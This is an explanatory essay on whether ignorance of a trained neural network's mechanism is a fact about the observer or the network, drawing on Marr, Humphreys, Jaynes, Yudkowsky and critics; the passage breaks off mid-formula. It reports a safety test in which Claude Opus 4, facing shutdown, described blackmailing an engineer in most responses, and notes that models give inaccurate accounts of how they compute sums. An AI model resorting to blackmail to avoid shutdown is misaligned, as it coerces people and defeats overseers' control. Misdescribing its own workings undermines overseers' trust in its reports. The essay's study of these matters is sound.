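# Whether not knowing how a neural network works is a fact about the observer or about the network

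## What is known and what is not known about a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. Neural networks translate text, recognise faces, play chess and write software, and the best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Engineers choose the general shape of the network, supply examples, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the solution to the task by hand. The engineers can then print out every one of those numbers, but in most cases they cannot explain how the numbers together solve the task. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether this is a fact about the observer or about the network.

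### Units, weights and training

A network is built from units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* covers three popular choices of function: the sigmoid, the tanh and the relu. The simplest is relu, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so relu(3) is 3 and relu(−3) is 0. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without a function that bends, as relu does at zero, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can. With one, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired.

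Training sets the network's weights, a term that usually includes the biases. The weights start at random values. The network runs on an example, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, then calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. Each weight moves a little in that direction, and the cycle repeats over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

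The training procedure is well understood. The philosophers Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that students in a first machine-learning course often have to write backpropagation themselves, but they deny that the clarity of the procedure carries over to the trained network. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, gives a reason. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the final values of the weights, so they do not fully determine how the network solves the problem. In ordinary programming, somebody has to think of a method before the machine can carry it out, but nobody thought of the method that a trained network uses.

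### Two networks that pass the same test

Two networks small enough to work through by hand show what is missing. Each has two inputs, x1 and x2, two ReLU units, and an output that is a weighted sum of the two units.

Network A computes relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1).

Network B computes relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1).

Suppose the task is to output 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are only four cases to test. The last row of the table adds an input that is not in the task description.

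| Input (x1, x2) | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 − 2·1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Both networks pass all four tests, but they give opposite answers on (0.5, 0.5). Network A's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, rising from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falling back to 0 as the sum reaches 2. Network B's output is the absolute difference between its inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), the sum is 1 and the difference is 0, so Network A outputs 1 and Network B outputs 0.

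The two methods correspond to two standard ways of building the logical function exclusive or, both listed in O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Exercise Solutions*, the answer key to a machine-learning textbook. B's two units roughly compute "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first". A computes "at least one, and not both". Its second unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then cancels the first unit.

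Passing the same tests does not show that two networks use the same mechanism. More tests would help only if they included inputs on which the networks' outputs differ. For inputs between 0 and 1, A's output exceeds B's by twice the distance from the point (x1, x2) to the nearest edge of the unit square. The networks therefore agree at the infinitely many points along the four edges and differ at every point inside.

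The example also shows why someone can know a network's weights without knowing its mechanism. Network A is stored as nine numbers: 1, 1 and 0 for one unit, 1, 1 and −1 for the other, and 1, −2 and 0 for the output. Someone with that list can calculate the output for any input without noticing that it depends only on the sum of the inputs. A little algebra is enough to discover this in Network A, but a large network has billions of weights. Zednik adds that having their values may not even be the right kind of knowledge, because the weights interact nonlinearly and what the network represents often does not map neatly onto individual ones.

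A network's weights are the numbers learned in training. Its behaviour is the output it gives for each input. Its mechanism is the procedure by which it gets from input to output, described at a level that supports predictions about new inputs, such as "B measures the distance between its inputs". The weights determine the behaviour completely, but very different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, if we double every weight inside B's two units and halve the weights on the output, B still measures the same distance in the same way.

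Networks A and B are hand-built toys. They prove that weights, behaviour and mechanism need not correspond closely, but they don't show how closely these correspond in a network of realistic size. Interpretability researchers have recovered some pieces of the mechanism in networks of that size.

### Marr's three levels

Terms for describing this gap existed long before modern networks. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

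The computational level describes what a device does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because only addition meets people's expectations of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting the goods into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The algorithmic level describes how the device represents its inputs and what steps it takes. For instance, it might represent prices as decimal digits and add them from the right with a carry. The implementation level describes which physical parts perform those steps. A child using a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a register built from transistors.

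Networks A and B do the same thing at the computational level, at least for the four specified inputs. Either could control a staircase light that has a switch at each end and should be lit when exactly one switch is up. Both could also run on the same chip. They differ at the level in between, the algorithm, where one uses a sum and the other a difference. Marr observed that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits, and he used this to test theories of human vision. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio rejected their own first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes because psychological experiments fitted a different algorithm for the same task. The input (0.5, 0.5) tests the two networks in the same way. Neither network gets it wrong, because the task doesn't define an answer for a switch stuck halfway, but the difference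 would still matter to someone installing the light.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply the levels to current systems. The hardware consists of logic gates that follow simple rules. The software specifies a series of matrix multiplications that turns input text into output text. The developers wrote the training objective themselves. Although each level appears to be understood, these systems show abilities that nobody managed to predict from the objective, the data and the architecture. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the procedure behind a network's decisions remains hard to understand.

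The puzzle comes partly from the word "algorithm", which can refer to two things. One is the matrix multiplications, which people know perfectly but which are the same for every network of a given shape. Networks A and B, for example, both take two inputs, form two weighted sums, apply relu and add the results. The other is the procedure that the particular weights produce within those shared steps, and this is the algorithmic level in the sense that matters for a trained network. This procedure distinguishes A from B, and people cannot learn it from the shared steps alone.

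How much the other levels help is less settled. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places the study of artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. It treats the training objective as the well-understood part, from which people can reason about the less familiar behaviour of the trained system. This follows Marr, who thought the computational level was the most important and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. For A and B, though, the objective is the first four rows of the table, and nobody can deduce the fifth row from those four.

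### Opacity and the observer

Philosophers call this lack of knowledge opacity. Most of them start from Paul Humphreys's definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to an agent X at a time t if it has at least one "epistemically relevant" element that X does not know at t. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all such elements.

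Humphreys was writing about computer simulations in science, whose calculations are too fast and complicated for any person or group to follow in practice. But his definitions mention only a process and an agent, so they apply unchanged to neural networks. He deliberately left "epistemically relevant" loose, since a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs to accept the theorem may be trivial to another. Zednik is slightly more precise, counting an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output.

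Both definitions refer to an observer, and the weaker one also refers to a time. B was opaque to someone who had seen only the first four rows of the table, because that person did not know how it worked. A minute later, after the person had read the formula and a line of explanation, B was no longer opaque to them, although B itself had not changed. The definition of essential opacity explicitly mentions the observer's nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) concludes that an essentially opaque process is opaque to every agent of the same nature, whatever their circumstances. Zednik reads the impossibility as practical and dependent on time, money and computing power, so that better tools could reduce it. These readings are hard to reconcile, because an agent's budget is not part of its nature. Critics have also found other faults in the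 definition.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state keeps its algorithm hidden. The second is lack of skill, because most people cannot read code. The third is the scale at which learned algorithms operate and the way they operate, and it persists even when an expert has full access. Publishing a language model's weights removes the secrecy, and giving them to specialists removes the lack of skill, but the specialists still have billions of numbers in front of them. People argue about this third kind of opacity.

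The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, notes that neither end-users nor engineers can survey the steps to a language model's output in real time, and doubts that they could always do so afterwards. Even surveying every step would not be enough. An engineer could slowly replay every multiplication and still be in the position of the person with A's nine numbers. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and there would be no obvious way to find turbulence or temperature in it.

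### Not knowing how is different from not knowing what comes out

People can predict a neural network's output without understanding the network. Anyone who has the weights can find the output for a given input by running it. Marr complained that running an early artificial intelligence program was often the only way to learn whether it would handle a particular case. He wanted an account of the task and the method, which more runs would not have provided.

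The two kinds of ignorance can also occur separately, as Duede and Davey illustrate with a pair of cases. In 1977 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reported a computer proof of the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They had reduced the problem to checking 1,834 graphs. The checks took the computer more than a month, and nobody could have done them by hand. Appel and Haken could say at any moment which graph the program was checking and how, since it did what they would have done, only faster. They knew the mechanism, but not the output until the program finished.

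Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network trained to sort graphs by whether they can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake on a test. Given the 1,834 graphs, it classifies all of them as colourable in about a minute. A mathematician might reasonably bet on this output, perhaps even before seeing it, but could not say what the network did with any of the graphs.

In some natural systems too, knowing the mechanism is not enough to forecast the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Mark Bedau's account of systems that are "mere mechanisms", with nothing hidden in them, but whose many interacting parts mean that the only way to find out what will happen is to follow the process step by step. So knowing a mechanism does not always let people foresee every output, but it does tell them something about inputs that nobody has tried. For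 example, knowing that network B measures a distance tells them that its output is 0 for every pair of equal inputs, while running B on (0.5, 0.5) gives the output only for that pair.

An observer can have all of a network's weights and run it at will, yet still not know its mechanism. Four views differ on what that ignorance is a fact about. On the observer view, it is a state of the person who lacks the knowledge, not a property of the network. On the already-understood view, experts do understand neural networks, and talk of a general ignorance is mistaken. On the system view, some of the opacity comes from features of the network or its training rather than from the observer's limits. On the relational view, opacity is a relation between a system, an observer and a question, as solubility is a relation between a substance and a solvent.

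## The view that the ignorance belongs to the observer

The observer view grew out of an argument about probability. The physicist Edwin Jaynes held that a probability describes what somebody knows, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a property of coins or particles. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) used the term "mind projection fallacy" for the error of mistaking a state of one's own mind for a property of the world. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the idea against people who admired neural networks because nobody knew how they worked.

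### Jaynes on ignorance and chance

The fallacy has two forms. In the first, people mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature. Jaynes's example is early peoples' belief in gods of weather and sea with minds like their own. In the second, people take their own ignorance as a sign that nature is indeterminate, inferring "nothing causes this" from "I do not know what causes this".

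Jaynes found this second mistake in quantum theory, which gives only probabilities for many individual events. The Copenhagen interpretation, long the standard reading of the theory, holds that there is nothing more to know about those events. Jaynes objected that an experiment can show at most that nobody found a cause. He imagined asking physicists how hard they had looked for one and being told that they hadn't tried at all, because the theory assured them there was none.

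This argument is hard to defend in quantum theory. Experiments based on a theorem by the physicist John Bell count against hidden causes that act only locally, so physicists have more evidence against such causes than a failure to find them. Jaynes has a stronger example about counting.

Suppose a detector clicks at an average rate of λ clicks per minute, and that for someone who knows λ, the clicks in one stretch of time carry no information about the clicks in another. The probability of exactly n clicks in t minutes is then

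e^(−λt) · (λt)^n / n!

which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. Some authors had reasoned backwards from this formula: if a long record of clicks fits it, the clicks must be causally independent. Jaynes replied that a programmer could write a hundred different programs in which a complicated rule fixes the time of each click from the times of the earlier ones. All of them could fit the formula without any sign of correlation. An experimenter who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of finding it by recording more clicks, and might announce that there was no rule.

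Jaynes also showed that these probabilities do not depend only on physical causes. If the detector averages one click per minute, the probability of exactly one click in the first minute is about 0.37. If it averages five, the probability is about 0.03. If someone then learns that exactly two clicks occurred in the first two minutes, each was equally likely to fall in either minute, so the probability that exactly one fell in the first is 1/2, whatever the rate. The rate is the only physical cause in the problem, but it no longer affects the answer because of what the person has learned, not because of any change in the detector.

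### From probability to mystery

Yudkowsky extended the idea in a series of essays, now on the website Read the Sequences. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, his example is old science-fiction magazine covers that show an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, and did not ask whether a creature with a different evolutionary history would see it. *Probability is in the Mind* uses the example of a machine that tosses coins. A person watching it can predict the tosses with no more than 50% accuracy, while a robot with sharper vision and a good knowledge of physics might reach 90%. Neither figure is a property of the coin because, as Yudkowsky writes, "a blank map does not correspond to a blank territory."

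Yudkowsky makes the same point about mystery in Read the Sequences' *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry", and the vitalists attributed it to a special vital force. This apparent explanation predicted nothing. Someone who said that a vital force moved the hand still could not work out whether a moving hand gives off or absorbs heat. Yudkowsky concludes that a phenomenon can be mysterious to a particular person but not in itself.

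Yudkowsky applied this view to neural networks in December 2008, while debating the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson on a shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Its chapter "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" opens with a man without technical training recommending neural networks to Yudkowsky: "They solve problems and we don't have any idea how they do it!" Yudkowsky answers that ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about one's own state of mind, so it cannot be what makes the networks work better. He adds that not knowing how your AI works is bad.

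Later in the chapter he describes how the fallacy discourages research. People who do not know how intelligence works come to feel that it is impenetrable by nature, and they mistake their own ignorance for a discovery that the problem is intractable.

At a live debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011, an audience member asked about the point at which somebody creates software that nobody can understand. Hanson said that we were already there. Yudkowsky complained of a "mysterian tendency" to be impressed by networks that people can train without knowing how they work, and said that, other things being equal, it is bad not to understand your own software. Hanson agreed. Yudkowsky later compared building a mind with building a star. He said we know that building a star is difficult because someone would have to gather an enormous amount of hydrogen in one place. With a mind, we look for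 a plan, find none, and experience that as difficulty, but we do not yet know how hard the job will be once it no longer confuses us.

### The argument from unchanged weights

Yudkowsky gives the conclusion more often than the steps. For neural networks, the steps would be these:

1. Two people can face the same weights, one knowing the mechanism and the other not.
2. The one who does not know can learn the mechanism while every weight stays the same.
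3. An intrinsic property of a network cannot vary from one person to another, or come and go, while the network stays the same.
4. So ignorance of the mechanism is not an intrinsic property of the network.

An intrinsic property is one a thing has regardless of what is true of anything else. Having nine weights is intrinsic to network A, but being famous would not be.

Networks A and B make it easy to accept that people can differ in what they understand, and can learn more, while the weights stay the same. There are partial cases for large networks, and Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares describe one in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. In 2024, language models commonly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce took a small model with this fault, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and gathered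 statistics on which words and sentences most strongly activated each position inside it. They then trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model to compare the two numbers, some of the most active positions were ones that usually responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

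The researchers had changed the numbers that the model produces while running, but left its weights alone. They therefore learned something about the mechanism of an unchanged network far too large to work through by hand, but only one influence on one answer. Nobody has learned the whole mechanism of a language model. When the argument is about the whole mechanism, its opening steps are claims about what could happen, and the examples support them only by extrapolation. Retraining a network to make it easier to read doesn't help the argument either, because retraining changes the weights.

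The step about intrinsic properties is sound, but the argument from unchanged weights does not rule out that features of the network explain the ignorance. Whether someone can lift a grand piano depends on the person, but the piano's weight, which is the same for everyone, is a large part of why most people cannot. Similarly, the ignorance may vary from person to person while the network's size or tangled structure explains why nearly everyone has it. Defenders of the system view start from features like these.

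The argument also fails to show that the ignorance is wholly a fact about the observer. Suppose a woman knows that network B measures the distance between its inputs, and overnight an engineer secretly replaces B with A. Her mind is the same in the morning, but she no longer knows how the network in front of her works. To know how it works, she has to be right about it, and that depends partly on the network. Zednik's reading of opacity as relative to an agent fits this case better than Yudkowsky's description of ignorance as a fact about a state of mind.

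### Laplace's demon

If no possible observer could learn a certain mechanism, everyone would be equally ignorant of it, so the argument from unchanged weights would not apply. It would also be odd to call such ignorance a fact about the people who have it. *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, by the philosophers Boge and Grünke, proposes a test for this kind of ignorance.

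They add a third definition, fundamental opacity, to Humphreys's two, both of which refer to a particular agent. A process is fundamentally opaque if every agent, whatever its nature, lacks some relevant piece of information about it at every time, though the missing piece may differ from agent to agent. This definition singles out no agent and no time, so fundamental opacity would be a property of the process alone. They call all other opacity contingent.

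To tell the two apart, Boge and Grünke ask whether the process would be opaque even to Laplace's demon. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence vast enough to know all of the past and future with certainty. Boge and Grünke need a less powerful demon, one that can find out an algorithm's starting conditions, compute vastly faster than any human, and trace errors in the hardware and software.

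Boge and Grünke's main example is a set of networks that physicists trained to pick out signs of new particles in simulated collisions. With five hidden layers of 300 units each, such a network has more than a trillion paths along which information can travel, too many for any person to follow. Training may also adjust the weights over tens of thousands of rounds without any human decision, and nobody can recover those steps from the final weights. But the demon could follow every path and, given the data and the starting weights, recompute every step of the training. They conclude that both kinds of opacity are contingent.

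The step from computing to understanding is doubtful. Boge and Grünke concede in a footnote that the demon would not necessarily gain insight by executing the algorithm. They follow the physicist Richard Feynman, for whom understanding an equation means being able to tell what its solutions are like without solving it. Like the person with network A's nine numbers, the demon could calculate every output and would still have to notice the pattern. Boge and Grünke think its computing power would give it an excellent basis for doing so, and they are surely right about network A. It is less clear what the demon would have to notice in a network whose behaviour has no compact description. Mathematical results on how hard it is to search for such patterns also apply to any observer weaker than the demon.

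Boge and Grünke find one kind of ignorance that might defeat this view. Physicists want to know what a network has learned about particle collisions, as well as how it sorts them. Chang and colleagues, whose work they discuss, removed information about chosen variables from simulated data and measured how well a network could still separate signal from background. In one simulation, removing the particles' reconstructed mass made the network no better than chance. In another, where the hypothetical new particle interacted only with "left-handed" particles, the researchers also had to remove a variable related to the angles at which the products flew apart.

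But Chang and colleagues had put the new particle into the simulation themselves, so they knew which variables to try. In real data from an unexplored range of energies, a network might flag something for which nobody has a theory. Boge and Grünke call the missing theory a case of "model-opacity", and they speculate that even the demon might be unable to understand such a case. If so, the demon would lack a theory of what had collided, but it could still know exactly how the network sorts collisions. This gives no reason to think that a network's mechanism is hidden from every possible observer.

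### What follows and what does not

If the observer view is right, ignorance of how a network works is no sign that the network is powerful. Still, the man in Yudkowsky's conversation had noticed something real, because power and ignorance did go together in the particle physics experiment. The deep networks there received fairly raw measurements, such as the momentum of each particle. They outperformed shallower networks and decision trees that received both these measurements and quantities physicists had worked out for the purpose, such as reconstructed masses. Boge and Grünke remark that this greater success came with a loss of immediate insight into how the physical variables are related. Power and ignorance probably went together because the deep networks could form combinations of measurements that no physicist had supplied. The networks would perform just as well if a physicist later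 worked out those combinations.

It also follows that our failure to find something is strong evidence against its existence only if the search was good enough to have found it. Jaynes's question about how hard the physicists had looked applies here too. Yudkowsky and Soares guess, on If Anyone Builds It, that in early 2025 the effort to interpret AI systems had about 0.1% as many people as the effort to make them more capable, and 0.01% as much money. After a search that small, the lack of a complete account is weak evidence that none exists.

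The missing knowledge may still be hard to get, or beyond human reach. In a comment on the 2008 essay, Hanson suggested that some systems may be just a mass of details, which nobody can master without mastering the details. He did not find the record of powerful insights in AI encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people are likely to reach them in a reasonable time. The argument from unchanged weights doesn't settle either question, since it would hold even if learning the mechanism took a million years.

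Yudkowsky and Soares now accept that a language model may have no short and complete description. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, also on If Anyone Builds It, they write that this is because the machinery behind a single behaviour might be spread over a thousand places, and that ChatGPT could remain hard to understand after decades of study. They compare it to a burning log. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away, but people did learn what fire is.

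They are more confident about intelligence in general. Brains that evolved to chip stone axes can also design nuclear reactors, which suggests to them that intelligence follows a regular pattern that people could learn. This is a reason to expect a theory of intelligence, but such a theory may not explain what a particular set of weights does.

### Is the thesis trivial?

A critic might accept this view but object that, taken literally, it is close to a truism. Ignorance is a lack of knowledge, only something with a mind can have or lack knowledge, and nobody ever thought that an engineer's ignorance was located in the network.

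People can accept a truism and still reason in ways that conflict with it. Kelvin would presumably have agreed that his ignorance of biology was his own, yet he inferred from it that no scientific inquiry could explain living things. The man who recommended neural networks treated his ignorance as one of their selling points. The thesis is useful against inferences like these. Ordinary language makes them easy to draw, because we call a network "opaque" just as we call it "large". Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write of a model's "inscrutable weights" on If Anyone Builds It. The phrase is harmless if it is short for "weights that people have so far failed to interpret".

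The critic is right that the mind projection fallacy is no objection to more careful opponents. Someone who says that a network's structure makes it hard to understand has not confused a state of mind with a property of the world, any more than someone who says that a piano is hard to lift.

### Networks succeeded without the understanding

Another objection is that events proved Yudkowsky wrong. Companies built very capable systems out of neural networks without first working out how intelligence works, which in 2008 he seemed to think would not happen.

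Much in the essay supports that reading. He says it is hard to build a flying machine if you know only that birds somehow fly, and that you need a concept of aerodynamic lift. He then lists five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence. The one closest to what companies later did is to buy a supercomputer that matches the brain's operations per second and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. The others are to wait for the internet to become intelligent, to enter a vast number of common-sense facts, to copy a scanned brain, and to evolve an AI by simulated natural selection. He grants that copying a brain and simulating evolution would eventually work, given enough resources, but he doesn't say this of the supercomputer plan.

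MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* reposted the essay for discussion, with a summary stating that real progress requires truly understanding what you are trying to make. An early commenter objected, "You can build things you don't understand," and pointed out that people routinely did so with machine learning, which beat other methods.

On the other reading, Yudkowsky was attacking bad reasons for hope and made no forecast about neural networks. He introduces the five plans as ways of convincing yourself that you can build AI without understanding intelligence, but immediately adds that "such a belief is not necessarily false". When the man says that neural networks solve problems, Yudkowsky does not deny it. He says not knowing how they do it is bad, and that someone who built an AI this way would have no reason to expect a good outcome.

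The two readings came up again in the discussion of a later post, *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. The post cites Yudkowsky's earlier writing as an explanation of why he did not expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks, then adds the narrower claim, in a parenthesis, that he was dismissing an analogy with the brain as a reason to expect it. A commenter replied that even with this qualification, the post misrepresented the 2008 argument.

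The essay's wording favours the milder reading, since Yudkowsky never wrote that neural networks would fail, but its emphasis favours the harsher one. A reader who took the remark about lift seriously would have invested little in training ever larger networks. Yudkowsky has since conceded part of the point. In an interview after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, he said that the model had gone further than he thought this approach would, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

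Yudkowsky's mistaken expectation does little damage to the observer view. Builders' ignorance can affect which networks they manage to build, and he overestimated how much it would hold them back. He had expected them to need theory to find networks that worked, but they found them through training. Like some older technologies, networks worked before anyone could explain them. Once a network has its weights, however, it produces the same outputs whether or not anybody understands it.

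Yudkowsky and Soares now write, on If Anyone Builds It, that AI advanced because people found ways to "grow" it, while attempts to understand intelligence ran into years of dead ends. They still think the ignorance is bad. They compare modern AI with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to If Anyone Builds It, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant, because they would not have put a number there without knowing what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares think all the work on interpreting modern AI has reached less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, though they say they did not calculate the figure.

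## The view that experts already understand neural networks

Some writers deny that experts are ignorant of how neural networks work, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat the ignorance as real and want researchers to remedy it. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) objects to claims that neural networks are black boxes or that nobody knows how they work. It compares such claims to mysterianism, the idea that nobody can understand the human mind, and calls extending that idea to machines that people built "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

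### What engineers know about any network

Guest and colleagues list three things that experts know about a neural network, and hardly anyone disputes them. Experts know its structure, because they designed and built it. They also know its purpose and the mathematical function they trained it to approximate, meaning which outputs should go with which inputs. For a language model, the structure is a stack of weighted sums, the purpose is to produce text, and the function maps a stretch of text to the next token.

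Anyone who holds that experts already understand neural networks has to explain why so many scientists say they do not. Philosophers call an explanation of why people hold a false belief an "error theory". According to Guest and colleagues, "understanding" has no technical meaning in such statements, and the word has become part of a story that sells artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious.

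Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, describes how a sense of awe helps companies sell models whose output they cannot control by editing the connections inside. Without that awe, he writes, such a technology would just look shoddy. In one of his examples, the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 by giving it the role of assistant at an invented firm. Emails in the prompt showed that an engineer planned to shut the system down, and implied that he was cheating on his spouse. The set-up left two options, blackmail or shutdown, and 84% of the responses described blackmail. News outlets reported this with reminders that the inner workings of such models are a black box. Salvaggio thinks there was little mystery, because the model produced text to fit the scenario, as it would have if someone had asked for a story.

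Salvaggio takes a milder position than Guest and colleagues. He grants that nobody can say how a network draws specific correlations from its training data. But he argues that talk of black boxes distracts from what companies could publish at any time, such as the data and the hidden instructions they give their models. Burrell classifies this kind of opacity as secrecy, and interpretability research would not reduce it.

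The computer science lecturer Robin Hill defended a stronger version earlier, in *Bigger than a Blackbox*. The computer scientist Matt Welsh had written in January 2023 that nobody understands how large AI models work, and Hill asks what understanding them would look like. She sees no reason why a machine should pick out the same features we do, though people are puzzled when a network that recognises dogs has no unit that obviously stands for a wet nose. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and we would be amazed to find units for those. She concludes that we know exactly how deep learning works and merely fail to force the results into familiar concepts.

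Hill is right that an explanation need not use everyday concepts. But even if we stop trying to explain the dog network in terms of features like noses, some questions about how it works remain. Hill herself mentions that image recognition suffers from spurious associations between a subject and its background. A particular network might identify dogs partly by the grass behind them, and general knowledge of deep learning does not tell us whether it does.

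### What researchers say they do not know

Many people who build and study these systems disagree with Hill. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The book also reports similar admissions by Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2024 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*). *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem.

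Altman said that nobody understands a human brain neuron by neuron either, yet we can ask people to explain why they think something. Asking works less well with language models. Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that a model asked how it added two numbers will describe carrying the digits, although researchers who looked inside found that it used a quite different method.

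Three of these speakers run companies that sell AI, so Guest and colleagues could count their statements as evidence of marketing. But a company can also profit from the opposite claim. In November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter about AI policy. Its co-signatories included Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. The letter claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm later told the UK Parliament the same thing.

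Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the claim at a bipartisan US Senate forum, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December, he complained that people who predict disaster from AI do so "with minimal or no data".

Researchers trying to work out how neural networks function were astonished by the claim that this had already been done. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the internal mechanisms of networks, called it "massively against the scientific consensus". He is quoted in *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely about Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against an AI safety bill in California. Casado eventually acknowledged that the claim was untrue. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that Carmack had signed the letter without proofreading it. He called the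 claim "clearly incorrect" but added that the issue did not matter much to him.

Casado's retraction does not refute Guest and colleagues, because the investors said that recent research had opened the black box, whereas Guest and colleagues say that there never was one. The episode does weaken their error theory. Some companies gain from making AI sound mysterious, and others gain from telling legislators that it is under control, so we cannot tell from commercial motives which claim is false. The theory is also unnecessary if the scientists are right about what they do not know, because then there is no error to explain.

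### What the list leaves out

Critics of the preprint accept everything on the list but reply that it leaves out the algorithm, Marr's level between a system's purpose and its parts.

They illustrate this with a traditional chess program, which people wrote line by line. Suppose someone has bet money on beating it. She knows its purpose is to win, and she can see the computer it runs on, but neither fact helps her beat it. It would help to know that the program calculates only three moves ahead, because she could then prepare a threat that takes four. If she knew that it only looks up memorised positions, she could play strange moves until the game reached a position that is not in its memory. Even the source code would be useful mainly for finding out facts like these.

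If Anyone Builds It makes a similar point about a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle spin at different speeds in a bend. An answer about quantum fields would be true but useless to someone who asks how it works, because they want to hear about gears.

The programmers of an ordinary chess program know how far ahead it calculates because they decided it. Engineers who train a network on chess games do not decide whether it memorises or calculates, or how many moves it looks ahead. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this point: "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." This undermines the reason Guest and colleagues give for their confidence, that we designed and built these systems.

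Networks A and B both have two inputs, two relu units and an output that is a weighted sum. They also share a purpose, running a staircase light, and a target function, the first four rows of the table. An engineer who knows only these facts cannot tell whether either network's output for (0.5, 0.5) is 0 or 1. Because the facts are the same for both networks, knowing them does not amount to knowing how either one works.

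Guest and colleagues might answer that a network's structure includes its weights. The engineer could then calculate the fifth row for either network. But if training had produced those weights, nobody would have designed them, and she would still have to notice that A's output depends only on the sum of its inputs.

The test also counts against the claim that "we do not understand neural networks." Anyone who has followed the algebra understands A and B completely, and both are neural networks, so the claim is false as a statement about the whole class. The researchers who make it mean that they do not know the mechanisms of most large trained networks, and they would do better to say so.

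### From one unit to thousands

Guest and colleagues have an argument that is meant to cover large networks too. It starts from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With a single input x, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

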